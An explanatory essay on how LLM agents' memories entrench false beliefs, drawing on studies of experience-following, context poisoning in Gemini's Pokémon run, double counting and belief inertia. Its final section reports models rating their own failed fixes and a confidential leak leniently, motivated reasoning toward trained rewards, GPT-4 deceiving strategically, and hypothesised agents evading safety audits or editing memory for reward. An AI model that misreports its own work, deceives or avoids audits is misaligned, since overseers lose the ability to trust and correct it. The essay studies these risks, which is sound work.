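In *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025) studied this loop with three agents. One wrote code to answer questions about hospital records, another planned the path of a self-driving car, and the third identified attacks in network traffic. Most of the experiments used GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. The more closely a new task resembled one retrieved from memory, the more closely the agent's solution tended to resemble the stored solution. The paper calls this "experience-following". This makes such a memory useful, but an agent can copy a wrong solution as readily as a right one.

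To see how much this matters, the researchers started each agent with 100 or 180 stored examples and varied what it could add. In the strictest condition, the agent could store only attempts that matched the known answer. This stood in for a careful human reviewer, which few working agents have. The table shows the share of tasks each agent completed successfully.

| What the agent added to its memory | Hospital records | Driving | Network attacks |
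|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 16.9% | 40.5% | 60.3% |
| Every attempt | 13.0% | 32.5% | 60.0% |
| Attempts that a language model approved | 31.4% | 37.0% | 60.7% |
| Attempts that matched the known answer | 38.9% | 50.9% | 63.3% |

Two of the agents did worse when they saved everything than when they saved nothing, and the third did about the same. Using a language model's approval instead of the known answer to decide what to save had mixed results. It nearly doubled the hospital agent's success rate compared with saving nothing, even though the approval was only the agent's own signal that it had finished the task. For the driving agent, a model judged each path in a separate prompt, but the agent still did worse than when it saved nothing.

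These scores alone don't prove that the agents were copying errors, because a larger memory also changes which examples they retrieve. A further test with the driving agent controlled for this by keeping the retrieved examples the same but replacing the agent's own past paths with the correct ones. Performance improved immediately. When the memory accepted every attempt or relied on the model's judgment, the advantage of the corrected examples grew as the run went on, as one would expect if new errors kept entering the memory and influencing later paths. With the strict filter, this advantage disappeared. After about 2,000 tasks, the agent did slightly better with its own paths than with the correct ones, which surprised the researchers.

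Deleting bad examples helped more when the results were judged accurately. Xiong and colleagues removed records that an agent had retrieved several times with poor results on average. When they judged those results against the known answers, success rose from 38.9% to 42.7% on hospital records, from 63.3% to 67.7% on network attacks, and by about one point on driving. When a language model judged the results instead, success fell from 60.7% to 53.1% on network attacks and from 37.0% to 34.0% on driving, and rose by less than a point on hospital records. According to the researchers, a judge that knows little about a task can throw out good examples and keep bad ones.

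The study provides little evidence about whether an agent would keep following a bad example after learning that it was bad, because the agents received no such information during a task. It also used models from 2024. The researchers repeated part of the driving experiment with the stronger models GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 and found the same general pattern.

### From one rule to the next

Copying a solution requires a similar task, whereas a rule can affect many different ones. Agents that learn from experience often condense their attempts into rules, strategies or "skills" and store these for later use. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, describe how a faulty rule might then produce its own replacement:

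faulty rule → actions that follow the rule → record of those actions → new rule with the same fault

In error reproduction, the agent writes a new rule, but the error returns because the old rule shaped the actions it is now learning from. This differs from simple reuse, in which the agent retrieves the same faulty rule again and again.

Suppose the report-writing agent turns its misread timeout into a rule never to use the conversion service. For the next ten sessions it takes the slower route, and the reports come out fine. The session records accurately describe an agent that avoided the service and succeeded. A model that reads them for lessons could easily conclude that the slower route is the right way to convert documents. It could do so without seeing the old rule, because the agent's behaviour already reflects it.

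This is why deleting the first rule may not be enough. Wang and colleagues set out the effect of a deletion in three equations:

S⁺ = S⁻ \ R

D⁺ = D⁻ \ R

M⁺ = M⁻

If an engineer deletes only a faulty rule from an agent's stored rules, the rules derived from it remain, and so do the records made under its influence. The engineer could delete the derived rules too, but the agent could still derive the faulty rule again from the records.

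None of this makes the error's return inevitable. The agent may never retrieve the affected records, or it may draw a better lesson from them. Wang and colleagues write the probability that one round of rule-writing carries a fault forward as a product:

q × α × η

Here q is the probability that the records include some made while the agent had a faulty rule in its context. If they do, α is the probability that the new rule is also faulty, and η is the probability that the memory then accepts the faulty rule. With made-up values of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.9, the product is 0.18, so about one round in six would store a faulty rule with a faulty ancestor. Excluding all the affected records (q = 0) or rejecting every faulty new rule (η = 0) would break the loop, but both depend on knowing which rules are faulty.

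The formula covers only one round, and Wang and colleagues warn against reading α as a growth rate. Errors don't necessarily multiply, even if every factor is positive. A positive α also doesn't prove that the old rule caused the new fault, since the agent might have written an equally bad rule without it.

Error reproduction also makes it less reliable to compare a system with a fresh copy that works from the raw records. If a rule has shaped those records, the copy may reach the same false conclusion and behave like the original, so the original would appear not to be captured. A stricter comparison would include another copy whose records came from an agent that never had the rule.

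### How good the evidence for error reproduction is

Wang and colleagues looked for signs of this loop in the logs of agents that stored rules. The agents worked in simulated households, an online shop and ScienceWorld, and went through ten rounds of 50 training tasks. After each round, the researchers froze the memory and tested the agents on separate tasks.

The researchers had no direct way to know which rules were false, so they used test results. They flagged a rule if the agent had retrieved it at least three times and its success rate was at least five percentage points lower on tasks where it retrieved the rule than on tasks where it didn't. They then identified each rule's "parents", the stored rules that had been in the agent's context when it produced the records that rule was based on.

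In most of the six combinations of model and task with logs, rules with at least one flagged parent were more likely to be flagged than rules without one. The largest difference was 55 percentage points, for Meta's Llama-4-Scout on household tasks.

Error reproduction would predict this association, but difficult tasks could also produce it. Suppose an agent retrieves a sound rule about heating food only when it has to heat something, and heating tasks are hard. The rule would get a flag. New rules drawn from records of heating tasks would probably come up on heating tasks too, and would get flags for the same reason. The analysis also doesn't check whether a flagged rule contains the same mistake as its parent.

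The numbers are hard to assess. Wang and colleagues don't report group sizes, so the 55-point difference could be based on only a few rules. They also don't report how many rules qualified for a label or how they calculated the error bars. They acknowledge these gaps and add that they have not checked the totals against the detailed logs.

Two controlled tests provide better evidence about parts of the loop. In the first, GPT-5.5 wrote pairs of rules, one correct and one incorrect, for the same kinds of situation. Another model, Qwen3-Coder-Next, then attempted 30 tasks in AppWorld, a simulated world of apps and people. It completed 40% with the correct rules, 20% with the incorrect ones and 23% with no rules. The content of a rule therefore affects what an agent achieves, as the loop requires. But most of the difference between the two sets arose because the correct rules helped. With the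 incorrect rules, the agent completed only about one task fewer than with none. The agent wrote no new rules during this test, so the researchers could not see whether the incorrect ones would have led to others.

The other test examined what happens when rules stay in memory. On the shopping tasks, GPT-5.5 reviewed each new rule before the agent could store it, and the agent's final success rate rose from 38.7% to 46.0%. The researchers then gave the approved rules permanently to a second agent, which otherwise discarded its rules after every task. Its success rate fell from 56.0% to 44.0%. So rules that pass a review can still make an agent worse, perhaps because they suit some tasks but not others. Because the permanent rules never changed, this result also can't show that one rule leads to another. For both tests, the paper reports only overall success rates, not results for individual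 tasks or runs, so it is unclear how much chance contributed.

Regular pruning did not reliably help either. Wang and colleagues adapted an existing method, AutoRefine, which looks at the rules that have been used often enough and removes the least successful fifth of them every two rounds. In six comparisons with an agent that simply stored its rules, AutoRefine did better once, the same once and worse four times. This fits the idea that deleting rules leaves the source of the problem in place. However, AutoRefine also finds and writes rules differently, so the pruning may not be responsible for the results.

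One agent, Llama-4-Scout using both stored rules and past records, got markedly worse in the later rounds. It finished with a success rate of 7.2% on the science tasks, compared with 20.0% when it used records alone. By the end it was averaging 1.15 calls to the model per task, so it must often have stopped almost immediately. A bad rule that kept reproducing itself could have caused the decline, but so could other faults, and the researchers did not establish the cause.

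Wang and colleagues' evidence makes it plausible that a system reproduces its own errors, but does not show how often this happens or how much damage it does. They did not run a direct test, which would plant a false rule in some agents and not in others, delete it after several rounds, and count how often the same falsehood returned in each group.

### Gemini plays Pokémon

A long playthrough of Pokémon Blue in 2025 illustrates how these processes can combine. Joel Zhang, an independent developer, built software that let Google's model Gemini 2.5 Pro play the game from start to finish. Google's technical report on the model family, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), describes what went well and where the model got stuck.

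At one point in Pokémon Blue, a thirsty guard blocks the way until the player buys a drink from a vending machine and gives it to him. In the later remakes FireRed and LeafGreen, the guard wants an item called TEA instead. TEA doesn't exist in Pokémon Blue, but Gemini several times acted as though it needed it, and spent many hours looking for it or trying to hand it over.

The mistake began with the model's training, which evidently included information about the remakes. A fresh copy with no notes might well have made it too, so the TEA is not a clear case of epistemic capture. The second run supports this explanation, because Gemini had instructions to play as a complete newcomer and disregard what it knew about the game, and it avoided several mistakes of this kind. Google says the change seems to have worked at least partly, but may also have deprived the model of useful knowledge at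 a few critical points.

Once Gemini had made such a mistake, Zhang's software could store it in several places. The software kept a list of the model's actions and replaced it with a summary every 100 turns. Every 1,000 turns, it compressed the existing summaries again. Gemini also maintained a list of three main goals, along with others for exploration, preparation and backup plans. All of this went back into the context window.

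Google calls it "context poisoning" when false information about the game spread through many parts of this text, including the goals and the summary. It describes this as an especially bad form of fixation that often took a very long time to undo. Google discusses the claim about the TEA together with context poisoning, but doesn't say whether that claim spread in this way.

The list of goals and the summary could support each other. If the list includes finding the TEA, Gemini will spend the next hundred turns looking for it. An accurate summary of those turns will record that the search is still going on, which makes the goal seem worth keeping. If the goal were deleted, the model could write it again from the summary. The summary could carry the false assumption forward even if every sentence in it were true.

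Every 25 turns, the software had a second instance of Gemini review the play and try to point out mistakes. But this reviewer read the same context as the first instance, and Google names it as one of the sources of the fixations.

Some of the resulting plans were plainly bad. Gemini walked in and out of a house, hoping a guard would move. At other times it deliberately let all its Pokémon faint, which sent it back to the nearest Pokémon Center and cost it half its money, when it could have tried to leave on foot.

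The model also tended to repeat old actions once the context grew well beyond 100,000 tokens, although the window could hold a million. This resembles the copying that Xiong and colleagues found, except that the examples were already in the window rather than retrieved by a search. Google calls the observation anecdotal and links it to the fixations.

Gemini still finished the game, so its fixations did not last forever. The report doesn't give the number of fixations or how long each one took to undo, and it has no comparison run without summaries or stored goals. The case involves one older model in one developer's software, so it doesn't show how easily current models get stuck in the same way.

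## Why can contrary evidence fail to correct the error?

Good evidence may fail to outweigh copies of an error for three reasons. An agent may count one old observation several times, so that new evidence looks weak by comparison. It may avoid the actions that would produce new evidence. Or it may receive the evidence but ignore it or take it as support for what it already believes.

### Counting one observation several times

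Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability when new evidence comes in, is easiest to follow with odds. Odds of 3 to 1 that the conversion service is broken mean a probability of three in four, or 75%. Revising them takes one multiplication:

new odds = old odds × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of seeing the evidence if the service is broken, divided by the probability of seeing it if the service works. Suppose a broken service times out on 90% of calls and a working one on 30%, because the server is often busy. A timeout then has a likelihood ratio of 0.9 / 0.3, or 3. An agent that starts with even odds should put the chance of a broken service at 75% after one timeout, which leaves a 25% chance that the service works.

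Over the next few sessions, the agent accumulates five notes, all derived from this timeout. If it reads them as five separate failures, it multiplies by 3 five times and gets odds of 243 to 1, a probability of 99.6%. The correct odds are still 3 to 1. The agent copies its notes forward whether or not the service works, so each further copy has a likelihood ratio of 1 and should not change the odds.

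The agent then receives a status report that is 20 times more likely if the service works than if it is broken, so the agent should reduce its odds that the service is broken by a factor of 20. The table shows the resulting belief for different numbers of notes.

| Notes read as separate failures | Chance that the service is broken | The same, after the status report |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 13% |
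| 2 | 90% | 31% |
| 3 | 96% | 57% |
| 5 | 99.6% | 92% |

An agent that counts the timeout once goes back to using the service, but one that counts it three times still thinks the service is probably broken, even after giving the report full weight. A second, independent report would lower the five-note agent's belief that the service is broken to 38%, so double counting delays the correction without preventing it. But if the agent wrote three more copies of its note in the meantime and counted those too, they would outweigh the second report.

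Real observations can cause the same problem. Five calls within a minute may all fail because of one overloaded server, in which case they are much weaker evidence than five failures on different days.

The calculation shows what happens if an agent gives every copy full weight. A language model doesn't multiply odds when it reads its notes, and how much weight it gives to a repeated claim is a matter for experiment. Some memory software does perform this kind of arithmetic, though. Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Memory*, describe a store called BeliefMem that keeps several candidate conclusions about the same thing, such as "the service is broken" and "the service is busy", with a confidence score p for each. When a new observation supports a conclusion, the software raises its score:

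new p = 1 − (1 − p)(1 − Δ), up to a maximum of 0.99

Here Δ is a language model's estimate of the strength of the new evidence. The formula doesn't distinguish a new timeout from a restatement of an old one. If the first timeout enters the store with a score of 0.7, and three later notes restate it at the same strength, the score rises to 0.91, then 0.97, then the maximum.

BeliefMem also limits the damage by lowering a conclusion's score to 0.25, however high it was, when an observation supports a competing conclusion. A single success would then be enough to correct a belief based on any number of copies of one timeout. But it would also override hundreds of real failures, so BeliefMem avoids entrenchment partly by letting single observations change its conclusions too easily.

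### Never calling the service again

An agent that believes a service is broken has a good reason not to call it, but a successful call is the evidence most likely to correct that belief.

Suppose 1,000 agents use a service that works, and each starts out thinking it is equally likely to be working or broken. On the first call, 300 get a timeout, conclude that the service is probably broken, and switch to the slower route for good. Their reasoning is sound, since the probability of a fault given one timeout is 75%. The other 700 get a converted document and keep calling. Of these, 63 then get two timeouts in a row, which makes a fault seem slightly more likely than not, and they give up too. The number of agents with the false belief can only grow, because those that stop calling never try the service again.

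The opposite mistake, believing that a broken service works, is much less stable. If the service is broken, 100 of the 1,000 agents still get a lucky success on the first call and think it works. They keep calling it, and 81 of them suspect a fault after the next two calls both time out. Agents with an overly favourable belief keep using the service and so get evidence that can correct them, while agents with an overly unfavourable belief stop using it and get no more evidence.

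The economist Michael Rothschild analysed a version of this problem in 1974, using the "two-armed bandit", a slot machine with two arms whose payouts the player doesn't know. His player was a shop choosing between two prices. Even if the shop experiments optimally, it may settle permanently on the less profitable price, because after some bad luck with the better one, trying it again costs more than it seems worth. So avoiding an option can preserve a mistaken belief about it, even when the reasoning is sound.

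Denrell and March (2001), in *Adaptation as Information Restriction*, named the general pattern the "hot stove effect", after Mark Twain's cat, which sits on a hot stove once and afterwards avoids cold ones too. They showed that any process that repeats what has succeeded will be biased against options that at first look worse than they are. The bias is strongest against risky options, which are more likely to start badly, and against new ones. It can make people and organisations look timid or opposed to change even if they are neither.

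Denrell and March also found that the bias weakens when learning is slower, less precise or less reliably remembered. Never losing a note can therefore be a disadvantage for the report-writing agent, because if it forgot the timeout, it would call the service again. But according to Denrell and March, the same conditions also make a learner more likely to persist with options that really are bad.

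Denrell's *Adaptive Sampling Policies Imply Biased Beliefs* extends the theory to learners that use an option less after a bad experience but don't drop it. They still collect less evidence about the options they underrate, so they take longer to discover that they have underrated an option than that they have overrated one.

An agent could deliberately retry the service on one task in ten. A working service succeeds on 70% of calls, so each task would have a 7% chance of producing a success, and the first would come after about 14 tasks on average. One success would lower the agent's belief in a fault from 75% to 30%, and the agent would start using the service again. But if the agent had counted the same timeout five times, one success would lower its belief only to 97%. The agent would then need at least three successes, which would take more than 40 tasks on average. And if the service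 were broken, the agent would keep wasting a call on one task in ten.

Liao and colleagues use almost the same example, an agent that stops calling a service after several timeouts, and call the result "self-reinforcing error". They add that an agent whose memory holds only the verdict can't recover from memory the alternative it rejected, that the service was temporarily busy. It would have to learn this from new evidence.

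Liao and colleagues tested BeliefMem on 102 strongly misleading entries from its memory of household tasks. Each entry contradicted the best action and ranked high enough for the agent to retrieve it, while the correct conclusion did not. They then supplied ten updates containing a mix of valid and misleading hints. BeliefMem ranked the correct conclusion above the false one in nearly twice as many cases as a memory that kept a single conclusion, and needed 4.75 updates on average to do so. This shows that keeping alternatives makes a memory easier to correct once evidence arrives. The researchers supplied all the evidence, though, so the test didn't measure whether an agent would look for it. In the main household tests, too, they built the memory from expert demonstrations before the agents started, so an agent's avoidance could not affect what the memory contained.

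### False notes on the island

The island agents that Cloos and colleagues left alone for thirty hours were more able to show avoidance, because they chose their own activities and wrote their own notes. One of them was the agent with the false note that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them. An agent that follows such a note will rarely place blocks, so it has little chance to discover that placing works.

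Two agents with thirty hours' experience built towers no more than four blocks high, while every tower built by the thirteen new agents was taller. The agent with the false note was also among the weakest builders in its group. It had recorded how to make extra blocks by throwing the rock hard, so a shortage of blocks could not explain its low towers.

Another agent was the only one of the thirteen that never recorded how to combine jumping and moving to get onto a raised platform. It never stood on a platform during its thirty hours or in the later tests. It spent most of its time laying out pictures on the ground, and in 25 sessions in a row it read its list of finished shapes and chose a new one. This looks like the bias against new activities that Denrell and March describe, since a record of successful drawings led to more drawings. But the agent didn't know the technique, rather than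 falsely believing that jumping fails, and the study doesn't explain why it never learned it.

Even a correct note can keep an agent from a better method. One agent had discovered that a block thrown in mid-jump flies much higher. When the researchers erased this from its notes, the agent took 19 minutes instead of 60 seconds to throw a block onto the island's highest point. Yet it got more objects there in total, apparently because it went back to placing them by hand, which was slower but more reliable.

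The agents rarely deleted anything they had written, and their files grew throughout the run. A false note would therefore normally stay until something led the agent to test it. Cloos and colleagues did not check whether avoidance had preserved the note about placing blocks.

### Reading new evidence through an old belief

Even when contrary evidence arrives, it can fail to correct the error if the agent ignores or misreads it. In *First Impressions Matter*, Rabin and Schrag (1999) draw on earlier psychological research to distinguish these two failures. In an experiment by Bruner and Potter, about 90 people watched blurred pictures come slowly into focus. Fewer than a quarter of those who started with a very blurred picture identified it, compared with over half of those who started with a slightly blurred one, although everyone saw the same final image. Early guesses made it harder to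 recognise better evidence later. People who stop paying attention in this way don't become surer of their guess, but people who misread the evidence can become more certain each time it contradicts them.

Rabin and Schrag built a mathematical model of how people misread evidence. A person starts out thinking two hypotheses are equally likely, then receives a series of signals that point to the true one more often than not. Whenever a signal goes against the hypothesis the person currently favours, there is some chance they misread it as support. The person doesn't know this and otherwise follows Bayes' rule exactly.

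Suppose the conversion service works and the agent receives 100 status reports, each with a 70% chance of being right. About 70 reports say that the service works and 30 that it is broken. If the agent already believes the service is broken and misreads three in ten of the contrary reports as support, it adds 21 reports to the 30 and counts 51 for its belief and 49 against. It becomes slightly more confident in its belief, although most of the reports contradict it. If it misread only two in ten, it would count 44 for and 56 against, and would gradually recover.

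In general, if each report is right with probability θ, the false belief tends to grow stronger when the share of contrary reports that the agent misreads is greater than

1 − 1/(2θ)

This threshold is 29% for reports that are right 70% of the time and 44% for reports that are right 90% of the time, so weaker evidence makes it easier to get stuck in the error. Beyond the threshold, more evidence of the same quality tends to strengthen the false belief. Rabin and Schrag show that a person may then become almost certain of the false hypothesis even after infinitely many reports. Without the bias, the person would always reach the truth. Not everyone with the bias gets stuck, because the first impression is often correct.

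The model also implies that somebody who has just changed their mind probably has more support for their new belief than they realise, because until then they were misreading the evidence for it. For example, an agent that has only just begun to trust the service again may have recorded several successes as partial failures.

Rabin and Schrag's model describes people, so it doesn't show how often language models misread evidence. But an agent's notes could make a misreading last longer. If a document conversion succeeds after an unusually long wait and the agent writes "service still failing", later sessions will have only that note, not the finished document that contradicts it.

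*Trapped priors as a basic problem of rationality* (Alexander, 2021) explains similar cases in psychological terms. A prior is what someone believes before new evidence arrives. Alexander argues that perception combines raw experience with context, including the prior, so a strong enough prior can determine what the experience seems to be. Someone with a phobia of dogs is frightened even by a calm dog, and the fright seems to confirm that dogs are dangerous. This is also a form of double counting, because the old belief shapes the experience that the person then treats as new evidence for it. Gradual exposure therapy tries to provide encounters mild enough for the person to notice that the encounters are safe. An agent might similarly benefit from a test that leaves little to interpret, such as converting a one-page file and checking that it opens.

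Under Bayes' rule, no evidence can change a belief held with complete certainty. A probability of 0 means odds of zero, which stay zero when multiplied by any likelihood ratio. A probability of 1 is just as fixed, because it gives the alternative a probability of 0. Two of the status reports described earlier would reduce the agent's belief in a fault from 99% to about 20%, but no number of reports would change a belief held at 100%. This is one reason for BeliefMem's upper limit of 0.99. A plain note such as "the service is broken" contains no number, but an agent that treats it as beyond question acts as though the probability were 1.

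### Agents that overlook what they have just seen

Agents sometimes fail to use even strong, unambiguous observations. In one example from *Seeing Isn't Believing*, an agent in a simulated household sees a knife on a table, reasons that it still needs to find one, and goes to search elsewhere.

The researchers collected 100 cases like this in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, from agents they had trained on such tasks. To measure what an agent believed, they added a yes-or-no question, such as whether a key was in a box, to its history. They then took the difference between the model's scores for "yes" and "no" as the next word, and subtracted the difference they got when asking the question without any history. In a separate check, this measure matched what the agents then stated in their reasoning in over 90% of cases.

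The agent was asked the question at three moments. Before choosing an action, it had no strong view on average. After choosing, but before seeing the result, it had a strong, false expectation. Seeing the result moved it slightly towards the truth, but it still favoured the false answer. The paper calls this belief inertia.

When the researchers cut the history to the last two turns, 95% of the cases still showed belief inertia, so a crowded context window doesn't explain the result. The researchers had selected these cases for this failure, which means the figure is not the share of evidence that agents ignore in general. It does suggest that most of the cases were not epistemic capture, since little accumulated text remained to sustain the belief and an expectation formed a moment earlier was enough.

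The agents could use the information when they received it in another form. Adding an explicit description of the household's true state moved their beliefs to the correct side, and they completed more of the tasks.

The proposed remedy, Estimate-Verify-Update, has the agent write this comparison itself. After each action, the agent states what it expected, compares that with what it observed, and writes a revised description of its situation before choosing its next action. The table shows success rates without and with the method on types of task that the trained agents had not encountered in training.

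| Agent | ALFWorld | VirtualHome | ScienceWorld |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3.2, instructions only | 47.6% → 49.8% | 12.8% → 13.6% | 57.8% → 60.9% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained on examples | 50.7% → 56.7% | 20.0% → 34.4% | 13.7% → 45.3% |
| Qwen2.5-3B, trained by reinforcement learning | 70.8% → 79.1% | 24.8% → 36.0% | 52.8% → 70.8% |

Across all the tests, success rose by an average of 10.4 percentage points for the small models trained to use the method, but by only 3.3 points for DeepSeek V3.2, the one large model, which received the method as instructions. On familiar types of household task, DeepSeek's success rate rose only from 55.7% to 56.4%, or one more task out of 140.

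Longer reasoning alone doesn't seem to explain the gains from Estimate-Verify-Update. When DeepSeek instead reflected on its work several times, it used more text per step but completed 46.3% of the unfamiliar ALFWorld tasks, compared with 49.8% using Estimate-Verify-Update. The method also did better on science tasks than a system that only summarised the history. In the original 100 cases, it moved the measured beliefs to the correct side, and most of the change came when the agent wrote its revised description.

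The prediction may matter less than *Seeing Isn't Believing* claims. The paper says the agent makes this prediction before it processes the new observation. But the paper's formula for the prediction already includes that observation, and the agent is instructed to give the prediction, the observation and the comparison together. The agent could therefore adjust its prediction in hindsight.

The method also does little to solve the other two problems. An agent that never calls the conversion service has no result to compare with its expectation. A false claim can still pass from one description to the next, as in the summaries that *KEEPER* studied.

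### How models can be both easily swayed and stubborn

In the persuasion experiments, models gave up obvious facts without receiving any evidence against them, yet the household agents failed to register a knife they had just seen. This contrast may arise partly because the persuasion experiments used large commercial models, while the tests of belief inertia used much smaller ones and looked only at failures.

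But both results could arise because models don't reliably weigh the text in their context window by the quality of the evidence behind it. Most of the recent text may argue for a new position when a user is persistent, or repeat an old one when an agent is reading its own working notes. The same model could therefore give in to a user who insists that a service is broken, save the claim, and later hold on to it despite a single line of output showing that the service works.

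The form of the contrary evidence probably matters too. Kwon's agents abandoned a false clearance when an authoritative directory directly contradicted their memory by listing the correct one. The agent that saw the knife had to infer that its search was over. Explicit statements of the true situation helped in both studies, but in the cases selected for belief inertia, an observation alone often failed to correct the belief.

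Experiments support several parts of this explanation separately. Text without evidence can change a model's answers, agents sometimes overlook plain observations, and erasing one false note made one agent build better. The idea that errors persist in language-model agents because of avoidance is an inference from theories about other learners. The island study is consistent with this idea but didn't test it. The common cause is also an inference, since none of these studies exposed the same model to both a persistent user and its own accumulated notes on the same false claim. If the explanation is right, a given status report should change an agent's belief less when its notes repeat the old conclusion more often, even if all the notes come from one timeout.

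## Can accumulated beliefs come to serve the system itself?

The false beliefs described so far mostly harm the agent that holds them. An agent that avoids a working conversion service, for example, only slows its own work. Errors would be more worrying if they tended to favour the system, which could happen in three ways. A system might overrate its own work. It might come to believe whatever permits the behaviour its training rewarded. Or its memory might gradually fill with claims that last because they affect what it stores and reads, whether or not they are true. Each can occur without the others, so each needs its own evidence.

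### Overrating its own work

An agent often has to decide whether a result is good enough to submit or save, and the model that decides usually also did the work. *Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models on coding and computer-use tasks to see whether they rate an action more leniently when it appears in the conversation as their own. In the baseline condition, the models rated an action presented inside a user's message in a fresh context. In the other conditions, they rated the action in the same reply that contained it or in the next one.

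In one experiment, GPT-5 fixed software bugs and rated how correct its fixes were, and researchers checked the fixes by running the software's own tests. In a fresh context, GPT-5's ratings separated working fixes from failing ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. The AUROC fell to 0.92 when the fix was in GPT-5's previous reply, and to 0.89 when GPT-5 wrote and rated the fix in one reply. The ratings rose mainly for the fixes that failed. When Claude Sonnet 4 rated GPT-5's fixes in the same formats, the AUROC stayed at 0.99.

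In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated leaking a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh context, but 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Reversals in the other direction were five to ten times less common. Letting a model reason longer did not consistently reduce the bias.

The bias depended on where the action appeared in the conversation, and was strongest when the model had actually produced it. When the researchers showed a model insecure code in a fresh context and said the model had written it, its rating was typically within half a point of the rating it gave when they said another model had written it. Something like pride would therefore not explain these results well.

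In Khullar and colleagues' tests, moving the action to a fresh context for judgment was enough to avoid the bias. An agent usually reads a saved note from a file, not as its own previous reply, so it might judge the note fairly. But the note may contain a verdict from the session in which the agent did the work. If the agent overrates a failed fix and saves "bug fixed", later sessions start from the inflated verdict even if they add no bias of their own. Khullar and colleagues did not study long runs or summarised histories, so their results don't show how much this matters.

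Models may also defend an answer that only appears to be theirs. In *Catching rationalization in the act*, Mirtaheri and Belkin (2026) gave three small open models multiple-choice questions with a hint towards one option. The hint was an expert's opinion, a tag marking one choice as correct, or a fake earlier reply in which the model had already answered. The fake reply changed the models' answers most often. A probe, a small program trained to read a model's internal activity, could predict these switches before the model had written any reasoning. It was about as accurate as another model, GPT-5 nano, was at detecting them from the complete reasoning. The models therefore seem to have leaned towards the hinted answer before they produced arguments for it.

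However, the prompts also differed in their instructions. After the fake reply, the user asked the model to explain its reasoning, whereas the other two prompts told it to think step by step. Some of the models may have taken the request to explain as a request to justify the answer.

A separate group of studies asks whether models prefer their own answers to those of other models. A model that ranks its own answer first may be right to do so, so *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) holds the answer fixed and compares judges:

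answer rank bias = average rank from outside judges − rank from the answer's own model

If outside judges rank an answer third on average and the model that wrote it ranks it first, the bias is 2. A strong model therefore does not count as biased merely because it writes good answers. Models differ widely on similar measures. *UDA* (2025) reports self-preference from −38% to +90% on one set of questions, so some models rated their own answers lower than other judges did. Khullar and colleagues cite earlier work that traces self-preference to familiarity, because a model gives higher scores to text it finds easy to predict, including its own. This too would lead a system to favour its own work without any concern for its reputation.

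### Arguing towards what training rewarded

Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to produce whatever outputs the scoring system rewards. Howe and Carroll (2025), in *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, examined how a model reasons when later instructions conflict with what it was rewarded for. They trained five copies of Llama 3 8B, a small model from Meta. Four were each trained to favour one kind of everyday choice (safe options, risky options, immediate payoffs or larger later payoffs), and the fifth was trained to comply with harmful requests. They then gave each model written principles that called for the opposite behaviour.

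As training went on, the models followed the principles less and increasingly argued that their preferred answer was consistent with those principles. For example, a model trained to recommend immediate payoffs played down or misread principles that favoured waiting. A larger model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, scored the reasoning from 1 (fully genuine) to 5 (fully motivated, meaning the trained model worked towards a conclusion it already favoured). One of the researchers also scored 50 of the responses, matching Gemini's score exactly on 27 and coming within one point on 46.

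The opposite training conditions make this convincing, because random mistakes would not follow the reward. Both models started from the same weights. The one rewarded for safe options gave reasons to recommend them even when its principles called for risk, and the one rewarded for risky options did the reverse.

The study used one small model, and each test set had only about 60 examples. For the four preference tasks, the main prompt also asked the model for the correct answer before it worked through the principles, which encourages it to justify that answer afterward. Howe and Carroll also tried a more direct instruction, which usually produced the same increase in motivated reasoning, though less smoothly.

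Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a less clear case. Some models mistook real targets for part of an exercise despite signs to the contrary. However, Anthropic had told them that the setting was a simulation, and it saw no model pursuing a goal of its own.

A bias from training is not epistemic capture, because it is in the weights and a fresh copy would share it. But it could lead to capture if the system saves conclusions shaped by the bias to memory. Suppose training rewarded the report-writing agent for speed, while its instructions tell it to check every figure. The agent skips a check, reasons that the instruction applies only to long reports, and saves this as a rule. A later model without the bias might still follow the rule, because it would read the conclusion without knowing how the agent reached it.

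### How a stored belief can change what an agent values

Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, argues that memory can change an agent's effective values without retraining. An agent's beliefs about the world guide how it pursues its goals, so a new belief can change what it does even if its goals stay the same. Most beliefs don't change its effective values. A note about which folder reports belong in, for example, just makes the agent better at filing them. But if an agent meant to be helpful, harmless and honest towards people concludes that "people" includes some animals or AI systems, and saves this conclusion, it will apply the same instructions to them too.

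Herd expects developers to give agents this kind of memory because agents that learn on the job will be worth more. He also thinks it will be hard to block only the beliefs that change an agent's values, since those beliefs look much like useful ones. His "memory" includes fine-tuning, which changes the weights, so only the part of his argument about context and retrieval applies to a model with fixed weights.

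The argument shows that such a change is possible, but not that it would favour the system. Herd says that an agent that reflects on its values might become more coherent in a way that is good or bad for people. His evidence is reports of chatbots that claimed to be self-aware and to want to survive, and of long conversations between models that ended in radical statements. He calls this evidence noisy and had not tried to reproduce it. He proposed that researchers let agents form beliefs in a text-based virtual world and watch how their values change. In April 2025, he knew of no agent that directed its own long-term learning. Claude Code and the island agents have since kept their own notes, but the island tests measured skill, not values.

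DeChant makes a similar case about episodic memory, an agent's record of particular events that it took part in. He identifies four risks:

- An agent could use the record to sustain a deception, which requires keeping track of what it has done and what it has told others.
- It could retain private information that its user wanted it to forget.
- It could learn when safety audits tend to happen and avoid them.
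- Its behaviour could become unpredictable, because nobody knows in advance what it will experience or how it will use the memory.

DeChant's example of the last is a household robot that watches its owner borrow sugar from a neighbour. It later goes into the neighbour's flat alone to get sugar, because it did not understand that the owner had asked permission. The robot gains nothing from this misunderstanding. For deception, DeChant cites an experiment in which GPT-4, under pressure to break the law in a simulation, deceived strategically about three times as often when it had a scratchpad for its reasoning. A scratchpad is a crude form of memory that also gives the model room to plan, so the result may have little to do with remembering past events.

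DeChant proposes that people should be able to interpret an agent's memories, that users should be able to add and delete them, that developers should store them separately from the rest of the system, and that agents should not be able to edit them. The last principle addresses a direct way that an agent could come to hold self-serving beliefs. If an agent's reward depends on performance that it reports from memory, it may earn more by changing the memory than by doing better work. DeChant presents this as a possibility and reports no case of it.

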